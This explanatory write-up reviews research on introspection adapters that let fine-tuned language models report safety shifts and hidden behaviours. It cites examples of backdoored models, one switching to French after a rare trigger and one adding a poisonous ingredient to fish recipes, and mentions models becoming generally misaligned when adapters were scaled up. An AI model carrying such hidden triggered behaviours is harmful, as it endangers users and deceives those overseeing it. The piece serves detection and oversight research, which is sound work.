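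In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tried to detect side effects of fine-tuning, whereas researchers in the earlier studies had deliberately trained in the behaviours to be reported. They downloaded 213 adapters that other people had made for Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B. A judge model scored each tuned model and its original for harmful compliance on 1,523 prompts in 13 safety categories. They then trained the introspection adapter to report whether the tuned model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

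The researchers also changed the design. If h is a base matrix's output, Δh is the fine-tuning adapter's contribution and x is the input, an ordinary introspection adapter produces

h + Δh + B′A′x

where A′ and B′ are its own matrices. It never receives Δh as a separate input. The new version, which they call delta-aware, produces

h + B′[ A₁·norm(h) ; A₂·norm(Δh) ]

The semicolon joins two lists into one, and norm standardises a list. The introspection adapter can now process the original computation and the change separately.

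For the hardest test, the researchers held out some of the fine-tuned models and four categories: financial advice, sexual content, copyright and political persuasion. The table shows how often each method gave the correct direction.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer every time | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe on the activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
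| Delta-aware introspection adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

The delta-aware version was clearly better on Qwen, but on Gemma it barely beat giving the same answer every time. It did worse than the ordinary version on Gemma (26.3 against 36.7) on a measure that gives each of the three answers equal weight. When the fine-tuned models were familiar and only the categories were new, the probe did better on average than either introspection adapter. The self-reports can also use sentences to describe a change, and the delta-aware version's descriptions scored higher than the ordinary version's in every test.

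These questions still named a category, such as weapons or fraud. A researcher could ask about a category without having test prompts for it, but the answers are not yet reliable enough to replace the tests.

The reports are also a poor measure of how large a shift is. The most detailed version of the task allowed only five answers, from "substantially safer" to "substantially riskier". The formula is even more limiting, because norm removes the scale of Δh. If the delta-aware version covers every matrix that the fine-tuning adapter changes, doubling γ throughout that adapter would leave the report essentially the same, even though the model's behaviour could change a great deal. When Soligo and colleagues scaled up adapters that had seemed narrow, the models became generally misaligned.

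### When self-reports are wrong

Ordinary introspection adapters can also fail on deliberately trained behaviours. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested one on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. Seven had a hidden behaviour, such as switching to French after a rare trigger or adding a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes, and the eighth was a control. The share of reports that described the right behaviour ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the behaviour and how the model was fine-tuned.

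When the introspection adapter failed to find the model's actual behaviour, more than 95% of its answers described a behaviour the model didn't have. A confident report is therefore weak evidence by itself. An adapter study could test its neutral adapters with the same question, to see which reports appear even without the trait.

Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate reporting adapter for each model. They find a direction for the new behaviour by averaging the model's activations on its training prompts and subtracting the average on neutral prompts. The reporting adapter learns to keep that direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. Another part of the training keeps the answers in coherent English, so a model trained to speak French describes this behaviour instead of replying in French.

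This method detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports. It also predicted broad misalignment that wasn't obvious from the training data. But it requires access to that data, which someone who downloads an adapter may not have.

The share of correct reports doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs. A model that switches to French only when a rare trigger appears might still report the switch in every answer about its behaviour.
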